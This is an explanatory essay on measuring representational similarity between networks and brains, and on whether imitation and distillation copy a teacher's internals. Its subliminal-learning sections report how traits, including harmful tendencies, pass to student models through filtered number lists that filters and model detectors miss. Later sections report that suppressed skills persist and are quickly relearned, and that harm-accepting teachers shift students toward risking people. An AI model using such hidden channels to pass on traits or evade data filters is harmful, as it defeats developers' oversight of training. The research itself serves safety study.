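Similarity measures can be tested by checking whether they recover known groupings. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models from families that differ in architecture and training. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average within families, then divided by the typical spread. RSA separated the families by 3.95 on this scale, linear CKA by 3.91 and linear regression by 2.09. Brain recordings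 from four people gave a similar pattern, with the flexible measures distinguishing visual regions less well. Regression may separate the model families less well because different models share the information it can extract, or because it is too flexible to detect their differences.

Some evidence supports the second reading. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. They then had each model generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 models to each set, and often found that the model that had generated the judgements was not the one that fitted them best.

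The choice of items can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models by how closely their arrangement of vowels matched the acoustics. The trained models beat simple sound features by about 0.05 on RSA. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. The result for the four acts also depends on which acts were chosen. Two are plainly good and two plainly bad, so almost any system that separates praise from blame will score well. Including a white lie or a broken promise to a thief would make the test harder.

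### Scores that rise for the wrong reasons

**High dimensionality.** *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the standard form of CKA gives unrelated systems a score above zero, and that this baseline grows with the number of dimensions per item. For two sets of independent random numbers with $d$ dimensions and $n$ items, the formula gives roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 8,192 dimensions and 1,024 items, noise would score about 0.89, not far below the 0.96 between the person and the original model in the example above. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

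Searching for the best match between layers also inflates the score. Two models with 48 layers each offer 2,304 pairs of layers, and the highest of 2,304 scores will look high even if the models have no real similarity. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items and checking what score the same procedure then produces. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between language models and brain recordings remained after reducing the number of dimensions, so high dimensionality doesn't fully explain them.

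Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. In one dataset that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Several earlier studies had split these sentences randomly into training and test data, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training data. A regression can then score well just by predicting that the response to a sentence will resemble the responses to its neighbours.

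To test how well closeness within a passage alone predicts the recordings, the researchers built a baseline that contains no words. It gives similar numbers to sentences that are close together in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With random splits, it matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets, even though standard preprocessing had already removed slow drifts from the recordings, so that step isn't enough protection. When the researchers held out whole passages or stories, the baseline fell to zero, as it must, and GPT2-XL's score dropped but stayed above it. The baseline probably also picks up some real language processing, because sentences in the same passage share a topic, but nobody can separate that from the effect of closeness in these data.

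Properties of the stimulus can make two systems appear similar. For example, almost any system responds differently to long and short sentences. Feghhi and colleagues traced how this gives a brain score to an untrained GPT2-XL, whose weights are random. An early step in the network turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so adding up the activity over a sentence's tokens gives a larger total for longer sentences. The network also receives a signal for each token's position, so sentences at the same point in different passages produce similar activity. In the later analysis, position and the number of words accounted for over 98% of the brain variance that the untrained network explained.

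RSA has the same difficulty. In the vowel study, untrained networks had a median score of 0.50 against the acoustics, and a network trained only on images scored 0.33. Without these baselines, a reader could mistake an RSA score of 0.50 for a substantial finding. The equivalent worry for moral acts is that "steal" and "insult" appear near similar words and "help" near others, so any system that tracks word use would separate "help" from the other two. A useful comparison would include a baseline that captures only word use.

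### The same score with different neurons

These problems all inflate the score. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that even an accurate high score leaves out something important. In it, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained two sets of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They trained one set normally. For the other, they added a term to the loss that pushed neurons into specialist groups, so that some responded mostly to threes and others mostly to sevens. Both sets classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

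Average similarity to the normal networks barely differed between the groups on two standard measures. RSA was 0.958 for the normal group and 0.961 for the specialists, and CKA was 0.976 for both. The researchers then compared how each neuron's responses to the images related to those of the other neurons. On this measure, similarity fell from 0.958 for the normal group to 0.502 for the specialists. The specialists also routed digits through more separate pathways and did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, averaging 28% accuracy compared with 32% for the normal group.

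RSA and CKA miss the change because they are calculated from the distances between images. Many arrangements of neurons produce the same distances. For example, the distances can be the same whether each neuron responds to one image or all the neurons respond to every image. The researchers also found that 5% of the neurons recorded in a mouse's retina or visual cortex could nearly reproduce the full population's RSA and CKA scores. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what the other 95% are doing.

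The demonstration shows convincingly that two systems can score as similar on RSA while having different circuits, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The network was shallow, and the researchers had to force the difference on it. When they forced a larger difference, RSA began to fall, reaching 0.90. The extra training term also changed how sharply neurons responded and how they connected, so it isn't clear which change caused the poorer performance on blurred images. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that RSA and CKA were not designed to show that two systems have the same circuits.

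### What a high score supports

A high brain score on properly separated data, well above simple baselines, shows that a weighted sum of the model's activity carries information that is also in the brain recording. A high RSA or CKA score, with the same precautions, shows that the two systems arrange the tested items similarly. For example, a model that didn't distinguish good acts from bad ones would be unlikely to match a person on a well-chosen set of acts.

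Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, ideal readouts could make equally good predictions from either on any task that the input determines. But real systems have particular readouts with limited abilities, and two systems that contain identical information may use it for different purposes, as the thief and the helper do in the four-acts example.

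A high score also doesn't show that two systems use the same algorithm. A person might judge theft to be bad by imagining how the victim feels, while a model might reach that judgment from the words that appear near "steal" in its training text. The resulting numbers, and so the distances, could be the same. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to a study in which the length of models' written reasoning predicted how long people took over the same problems. Harder problems could increase both, even if the models and people reason differently.

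To find out whether the goodness number affects a model's choices, we have to change it. If we reverse its sign and leave everything else alone, the helper starts stealing, the thief starts helping, and the model that counts words still keeps its promise.

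## Do matching outputs require matching internals?

Reversing the helper's goodness number changes what the helper does only because the rest of the network stays the same. If a later step reverses the number again, the helper still helps. Two networks can therefore produce the same output for every input and still differ internally.

### Stretching a hidden layer

The simplest network with an inside has two layers and only multiplies and adds:

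$$y = W_2 W_1 x$$

The first layer's weights, $W_1$, turn the input $x$ into a hidden state $h = W_1x$, and the second layer's weights, $W_2$, turn $h$ into the output $y$. Now insert an invertible matrix $G$ and its inverse between the layers:

$$y = (W_2 G^{-1})(G W_1)\,x$$

$G$ and $G^{-1}$ cancel, so the output doesn't change for any input, but the hidden state is now $Gh$. For example, $G = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ multiplies the first hidden number by ten, and $G^{-1}$ divides that number's weights in the second layer by ten.

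Here is how this changes the person's numbers for the four acts. Words are listed first, and the output is the sum of the two numbers.

| Act | Hidden state: words, goodness | Stretched state | Original output | Stretched network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1, 9 | 10, 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0.1 × 10 + 9 = 10 |
| Keep a promise | 4, 8 | 40, 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0.1 × 40 + 8 = 12 |
| Steal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
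| Insult | 5, 2 | 50, 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.1 × 50 + 2 = 7 |

The distance from helping to keeping a promise grows from 3.2 to 30.0, while the distance from helping to stealing grows only from 9.1 to 13.5. Stealing, which was the act farthest from helping, becomes the closest. RSA between the two networks is −0.14, CKA is 0.32, and no act keeps the same nearest neighbour. A regression without a penalty can undo the stretch, so it shows no difference between the networks.

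With $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, -1)$, the network stores goodness with its sign reversed and reverses it again when reading it. This corresponds to the man who wants salad and perversely picks cake. None of these measures can detect the reversal.

### What noise does to the hidden layer

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the weight settings that give a two-layer linear network the best possible fit to its training data. They sort these solutions by what each one keeps small.

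| Solutions | What they keep small | Distances between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | The overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activity and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |

"Almost free" is literal. The researchers trained a network to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, and found weights that solve this task perfectly while the hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

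Noise in the weights removes this freedom. Suppose every weight jitters a little. The network multiplies the jitter in $W_2$ by the hidden activity, so large hidden states make it worse, and it multiplies the jitter in $W_1$ by $W_2$, so large output weights make that worse too. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected extra error is, up to a constant, proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

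where $X$ holds all the inputs. For the four acts this comes to 193 in the original network and about 4,350 in the stretched one. The lowest possible value is about 34, and a network reaches it by storing a single number, the sum of words and goodness. The output needs nothing else, so keeping the two apart only gives the noise more to work on. If the network had to report words and goodness separately, it would have to keep both.

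Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the error it causes depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $G$ does not change. Accuracy on new data also depends only on this product, so good generalisation is no evidence about the hidden layer in these networks.

Braun and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted the weights of one network until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. They changed other networks in ways that preserve the output exactly, such as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by the same factor, or adding neurons that feed into nothing. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplicating neurons did less harm, since the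 noise in the copies partly averages out.

This is a reason to expect some convergence in practice. Synapses are noisy, and many training methods favour small weights, so both brains and artificial networks may be under pressure to drop arbitrary arrangements. Braun and colleagues call this a bias in how systems learn rather than a general principle. The pressure is also toward the structure the task requires, which may be less than a person has.

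The training algorithm may also favour matching internals. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. To a good approximation, this acts like a penalty on large gradients. Stretching a hidden layer raises the gradients on one side of it and lowers them on the other, so only one balance minimises the penalty. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use this in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* to derive that deep linear networks of different widths and depths end up with the same hidden states up to rotation and scale, although almost all equally accurate solutions lack this property. The result holds even if one network receives its inputs in a different (invertible, linear) encoding.

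However, the result fails if training also penalises large weights, if one network has to produce its outputs in a different encoding, or if each network receives information that the other lacks. A brain and a language model differ in both their outputs and the information they receive. Ziyin and Chuang also note that measured CKA between real models has been around 0.2, whereas their theorem predicts 1.

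Ordinary training can leave large internal differences between networks with the same outputs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used SGD to train a network to copy another that draws a symmetrical skull. The copy drew the same skull but didn't represent the symmetry before its last layer. Such differences can affect what happens when the networks are trained further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand that computes $|x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, and trained others to fit the same curve. They then retrained all the networks on positive inputs only, making the slope shallower and then steep again 20 times. The hand-built network stayed much closer to the original curve on negative inputs. It had this advantage only when the slope changed in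 small steps, and lost it when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit the network's built-in symmetry. Developers also retrain language models after imitation learning, so two models whose outputs match at that point could behave differently after retraining.

### When the outputs almost match

Language models are more constrained than the two-layer example, because they output probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

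$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last hidden state for the input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a vector for each possible output $y$. Models that predict the next token and many image classifiers fit this form. An older theorem shows that if two such models have hidden states of the same size, use all their dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then their last hidden states are equal up to an invertible linear map. Their earlier layers can still be quite different.

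If imitation were perfect, anything that a linear probe (a simple readout) can recover from one model, another probe could recover from the other. But the linear map between the two models' representations could still be $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, which stretches one axis tenfold. The distances between acts could then be very different in the two models, and a comparison of value maps relies on those distances.

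Real imitators only come close. The usual measure of how close is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Averaged over inputs, the KL divergence is how much $q$'s imitation loss exceeds the lowest possible loss when $p$ is the demonstrator. For the $94 wallets, where the true rate was 72%, a model that assigns 55% has a KL divergence of 0.06.

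Nielsen and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee similar hidden states. They arrange one model's output vectors in a circle, then build a second model that assigns the same positions to different outputs. For each input, both models put nearly all the probability on the same output, so their output probabilities differ only in how they divide the remainder among the wrong outputs. As the researchers made the output vectors longer, this remainder shrank and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The dissimilarity between the hidden states stayed above 0.999, on a scale where 0 means equivalent.

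A made-up case shows why the remaining probability matters. Suppose two models continue "Keeping the money would be" with "wrong" 99.99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first model gives "dishonest" nine times out of ten and "green" otherwise, while the second does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is about 0.0002, so the difference would barely affect training, even though the closest alternative to "wrong" is "dishonest" in the first model and "green" in the second.

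The guarantee holds again if the distance counts unlikely outputs as much as likely ones. The 2025 paper uses such a distance, which compares how the two models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. If the models are within $\epsilon$ on this distance, the dissimilarity of their hidden states is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. GPT2-XL has 1,600 dimensions, so $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be informative.

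Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance, the typical difference between the two models' logits, which are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before their conversion into probabilities. A small logit distance does guarantee nearly linearly related hidden states. The KL divergence controls the logit distance only if every probability stays above some floor $\tau$:

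$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1 in 50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million. Real models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. The researchers also show that a better proof couldn't improve the dependence on $\tau$ by much.

These are worst cases, but the mechanism also appears in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice with two-dimensional hidden states. Truck images lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other, though the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). The KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which isn't close, so they illustrate the swapped seats rather than the theorem. In a test on artificial data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar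 hidden states. The later paper also reports image classifiers that copied a teacher's labels but lost most of the concepts the teacher encoded. Neither paper tests large language models, and other researchers have found linear similarity in models trained on the ordinary loss, so something besides the loss probably contributes to the similarity.

### Is human text detailed enough?

How far outputs constrain internals depends on how much information about the input the task requires. Almudévar and Ortega call two hidden representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the answer. Representations that contain the same information about the input are always functionally similar, but functionally similar representations can differ in details the task doesn't use. Functional similarity on a detailed task guarantees it on any coarser version of that task.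 The most detailed task is reconstructing the input, where being functionally similar is equivalent to containing the same information about the input.

They tested this on 58 image models by connecting one model's early layers to another's later layers through a learned translation and measuring how much accuracy remained. Many pairs worked well together even though their representations had low similarity. With the same hidden states, pairs almost always matched better when sorting pictures into 20 broad categories than into 100 narrow ones.

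Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for a yes-or-no task, checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and could tell the algorithms apart by the networks' hidden states. The same test separated two families of real language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of identifying who received a gift in a sentence. Agreement averaged 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier work also traced different mechanisms in the two families.

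Predicting human text is far harder than any of these tasks. The same weights have to predict court reports, apologies, advice columns and arguments about theft, so a distinction that makes no difference in one passage will matter in another. "Dishonest" and "green" may both be nearly impossible after one prompt, but many other prompts make one likely and the other implausible. The swapped-seats construction also works only if the model is almost certain of every answer. People disagree about what to do with a stranger's money, and when several continuations are plausible, the ordinary loss constrains their relative probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so this constraint helps more with contested questions than with settled ones.

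Text is a poorer guide to what people don't put into words. Members of the public who forecast the wallet results expected wallets with more cash to be returned less often, and people presumably write about honesty with the same mistaken theory in mind. A model could predict their opinions perfectly by learning that theory without learning the motives behind their behavior. Text would correct the theory only where someone had recorded what people actually did.

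The theorems also compare two models of the same mathematical form. A brain doesn't choose words by multiplying $f(x)$ by $g(y)$, so the theorems wouldn't show that a model that perfectly matches human text also matches the writer's brain. Matching detailed text can plausibly require a model to distinguish the considerations that people express and act on, such as an owner's loss and a clerk's dislike of feeling like a thief. But it doesn't determine how far apart the model places them or require the model to weigh them in its own choices.

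## Experiments that copy a network whose internals are known

Researchers can't easily test on people whether imitation copies a demonstrator's internals, because nobody has a full record of what goes on inside a person. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, and researchers can read every number inside the teacher. They can also give the teacher a chosen trait, switch off one of its parts, or repeat the same training with a different student.

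### A preference for owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every continuation that wasn't purely numbers in a fixed format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, training it further on the small set of remaining number lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls far more often than before.

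*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in experiments with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the change. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

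The filter doesn't seem to have missed any hint of owls. Cloud and colleagues read many of the lists and found none. Language models used as detectors couldn't reliably identify the trait either, and putting the lists in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, didn't reveal it. Changing the student gave stronger evidence. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano shifted another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. If the numbers somehow meant "owl", Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

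### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for much of this. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. Whatever the input is, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. In the simplest case, the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference. Its weights then change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

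$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the lesson. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the difference in outputs is no longer $J\delta$ and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step, but longer training can produce the same effect. In one test, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits from lessons that contained no digits and none of the teacher's scores for the digit classes.

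Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside both networks. For the teacher, they took the difference between its average activity with and without the instruction to love some animal, which gives a direction in the space of possible activity. For the student, they took the difference between its activity before and after it trained on the numbers. The student's direction became more closely aligned with the teacher's during training. In students of a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity to the instructed teacher's direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed around 0.1.

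These directions also affect behaviour. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activity along its new direction to its level before training, more than half of the trait disappeared. When they removed the teacher's direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. So imitation can copy an internal state that influences choices, even from outputs with no apparent connection to it. But the student was already identical to the teacher in every other respect. It already represented cats and having a favourite, so training only had to shift its activity along one direction. Building those representations from nothing requires much more learning.

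### How much of a preference is it?

The student's new preference can depend heavily on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standing instruction that told the student it was Qwen. At the most effective setting, 50% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when the same instruction was present. Without the instruction, 13% did, compared with 9% before training. Schwartz describes values as applying across situations, so a preference that mostly disappears without the instruction is a poor example of a value.

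Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on how the model is fine-tuned. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Training too few or too many added weights transmitted little, and training all the model's weights transmitted nothing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) does report transfer from training all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

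The main result of these experiments corrects the earlier finding that teacher and student must start from the same model. The experiments used sets of Pythia models that differ only in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. The measure was the number of students that, after training, gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

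| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the last row is well beyond chance, and some transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. In OLMo, a second model family, sharing only the initial random weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing, but using the same finished model helped a great deal. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text.

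Some of the signal was simply how often the teacher's lists began with each number. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies, then used them to randomly replace every number in a neutral model's lists. Pythia students trained on the altered lists acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's real lists, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%.

The researchers also had the student write ordinary text and trained it on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Starting the student and teacher from the same model gave no consistent advantage here. This is partly because a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, which the student can learn from. When the researchers limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, the transfer dropped sharply. Human text doesn't include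 such probabilities, only the words people wrote.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same.

A human writer and a language model do not share starting weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to pick up the writer's unstated tastes from unrelated text. The weaker transfer between different models is only weak evidence that it would. Those models were all neural networks of the same broad type, trained on human text with similar vocabularies, yet the typical rise was only one to three points. If a language model acquires human values from text, it probably gets most of them from passages where those values visibly affect what people say or do.

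### Losing a skill and hiding it

A network trained to copy a teacher can also retain things from its earlier training that the teacher lacks. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. Its outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. They also trained a third network, which started from random weights, to match the English-only model in the same way.

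The researchers then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly. The fresh student learned it about as slowly as its teacher, which had no earlier training in Korean. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the missing skills, gave the same pattern. Relearning speed is indirect evidence about internals, but the formerly bilingual model's faster learning is hard to explain unless it had kept much of its Korean.

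In practice, developers usually have a teacher in which they have suppressed the unwanted skill, rather than one that never learned it. In one such model, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Fine-tuning quickly restored the suppressed skill, but a fresh student trained on the suppressed model's outputs acquired it much more slowly. Lee and colleagues also found a method that takes less computing, in which they partly scramble the suppressed model's weights and then train it to imitate the unscrambled version. At its strongest, this method made the model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing. On a larger existing model, for which they had relatively little training text, the method had no clear advantage over the alternatives.

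Pretraining on human text starts from random weights, so a base model is like the fresh student. It can learn what people's writing displays, including the cruelty in novels and court reports, but it cannot learn an ability or motive that never affects what people write. Fine-tuning an existing model on examples of good conduct is closer to the bilingual case. The model may match the examples closely and still keep whatever it had learned before.

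### What a student keeps of a mechanism

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) traced how a teacher, the 12-layer GPT-2, and its student, the six-layer DistilGPT2, continue a run of numbers scattered among irrelevant words. They looked for each model's circuit, the set of parts it uses for the task, by replacing the activity of one part at a time with its average over scrambled prompts. They included a part in the circuit if replacing its activity cut performance by at least 20%.

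Three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, had clear counterparts in the student. One detects the numbers, one carries them to the end of the text and one helps to find the next number. The student depended on these heads much more heavily, apparently because the teacher has backups that the student lacks. Disabling the number detector reduced performance by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. Disabling each of the other two reduced it by 42% and 35% in the teacher, and by 73% and 78% in the student.

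Other parts of the mechanism changed. Two of the teacher's later processing blocks work out the next number, and a single block in the student appears to do the job of both. The student has no counterpart to one teacher head that responds to repeated items, or to a block that wrongly pushed the teacher toward repeating the last number. Haskins and Adams found broadly similar changes in two other pairs of models.

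The student in the GPT-2 study very probably started with copies of some of the teacher's layers, as its sister model DistilBERT is known to have done. All three matched heads have the same number within their layer in both models. With 12 heads per layer, unrelated networks would match this way about once in 1,728 tries. The matching heads may therefore be copies that survived training, and the missing ones may come from layers that were not copied. This makes the study better evidence about what distillation does to an existing mechanism than about whether imitation would build the mechanism again.

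### Training the internals directly

If matching outputs doesn't reliably transfer a mechanism, one can try training the student to match the teacher's internal activity as well. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, did this with a Llama 3 teacher of 8 billion parameters and smaller students from the same family. One task was to keep track of which object is in which box. The other was to work out what a character in a story believes after someone moves an object behind her back. The researchers paired heads whose removal did similar amounts of damage in the two models, then added a penalty for low CKA between them:

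$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \text{CKA})$$

These are the accuracies of the 3-billion-parameter student when they trained only the heads in its circuit:

| Training | Objects in boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Outputs only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Internals only | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Outputs and paired internals | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Outputs and randomly paired internals | 0.63 | 0.49 |
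| Teacher, for comparison | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The drop under random pairing shows that extra internal training helps only when the student matches the right parts. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the student's circuit with all the student's other heads disabled. It scored 0.79 on the box task after the combined training, compared with 0.71 after they trained the entire student on outputs alone. Output training improved the student but put less of the ability where the teacher has it. The pairing method is crude, though, because two equally important heads can do different jobs.

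Matching internals without outputs did little for the boxes and made the belief task worse. In a more extreme case, Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, damaged a language model and then trained it until the CKA between its layers and the original's was about 0.99. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was still 100 to 10,000 times the original's, and it almost never chose the same next token. Training on the original's output probabilities instead brought the perplexity to within about 1% of the original's and next-token agreement to 98%, but the internal activity was no better aligned than before.

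Han groups all rotated and rescaled versions of a layer's activity into one equivalence class because a later layer can undo those changes. A CKA near 1 shows that the repaired activity is close to the right class, but CKA does not measure the later layer's weights, which determine how the network uses that activity. Output matching restored the model only on the kinds of text in the training data.

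### Attitudes to harm in science answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied the willingness to put people at risk to achieve a goal, which is closer to moral values than owls and number sequences are. They trained two versions of the same teacher on 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a planned change has a two percent chance of injuring someone. One version learned to hold the change back, and the other learned to go ahead.

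Both versions and an unmodified one then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could get right, and used only correct answers. They trained each student on the answers of only one of these teachers, using students from three other model families or generations. They then put the students in charge of imaginary operations where reaching the goal would put people at risk. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each student avoided the harm.

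| Teacher | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | 35 | 31 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | Ministral | 14 | 19 | 25 | 34 |
| Qwen3 | Granite | 24 | 28 | 45 | 52 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 44 |
| Mistral | Ministral | 14 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Mistral | Granite | 24 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

With Qwen3 teachers, all three students lined up in the expected order. When Tang and Yen retrained two of them with different random seeds, the gap between the extremes stayed between 17 and 28 points. The effect is relative, since two students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than they had before training. With Mistral teachers the effect was weaker, and Granite showed essentially none. The study doesn't establish why. The difference between the teachers doesn't explain it, because the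 two Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, almost as much as the 31 points between the Qwen3 teachers. Whether the student and teacher come from the same company doesn't explain it either, because Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers and shifted less than Qwen2.5 did.

Much of the gap came from about 2% of positions, where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5, while leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it appreciably. The effect remained when another model paraphrased the answers, so exact wording can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the teachers' answers also include different considerations, which a paraphrase would keep.

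It's unclear whether the students acquired concern for people. The more harm-avoiding students also tended to give up their goal more often when only property was at stake, which looks like general caution. Their willingness to comply with harmful requests followed no consistent pattern. Tang and Yen measured choices rather than internal states, so their results don't show whether the students weigh harm as their teachers do or have just become more hesitant. Even so, these students came from different starting models, and imitating correct answers about science changed how they chose between a goal and someone's safety.

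### From network teachers to human ones

The failures in these experiments probably apply to human demonstrators better than the successes do. Lee and colleagues' student networks had the teacher's exact probabilities and the same architecture, yet one matched the teacher's outputs while having different underlying abilities. Human text provides less information per word and comes from a demonstrator built quite differently from the network, though the text's variety may partly make up for this.

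In most of the successful experiments, the student already had nearly everything it needed. The student of a teacher that preferred owls only had to learn that preference, and the students in *Imprinting* already had concepts of injuries, budgets and deadlines. Pretraining has to produce all of that from random weights. These experiments are therefore better evidence of whether imitation can adjust existing values than of whether it can create them.

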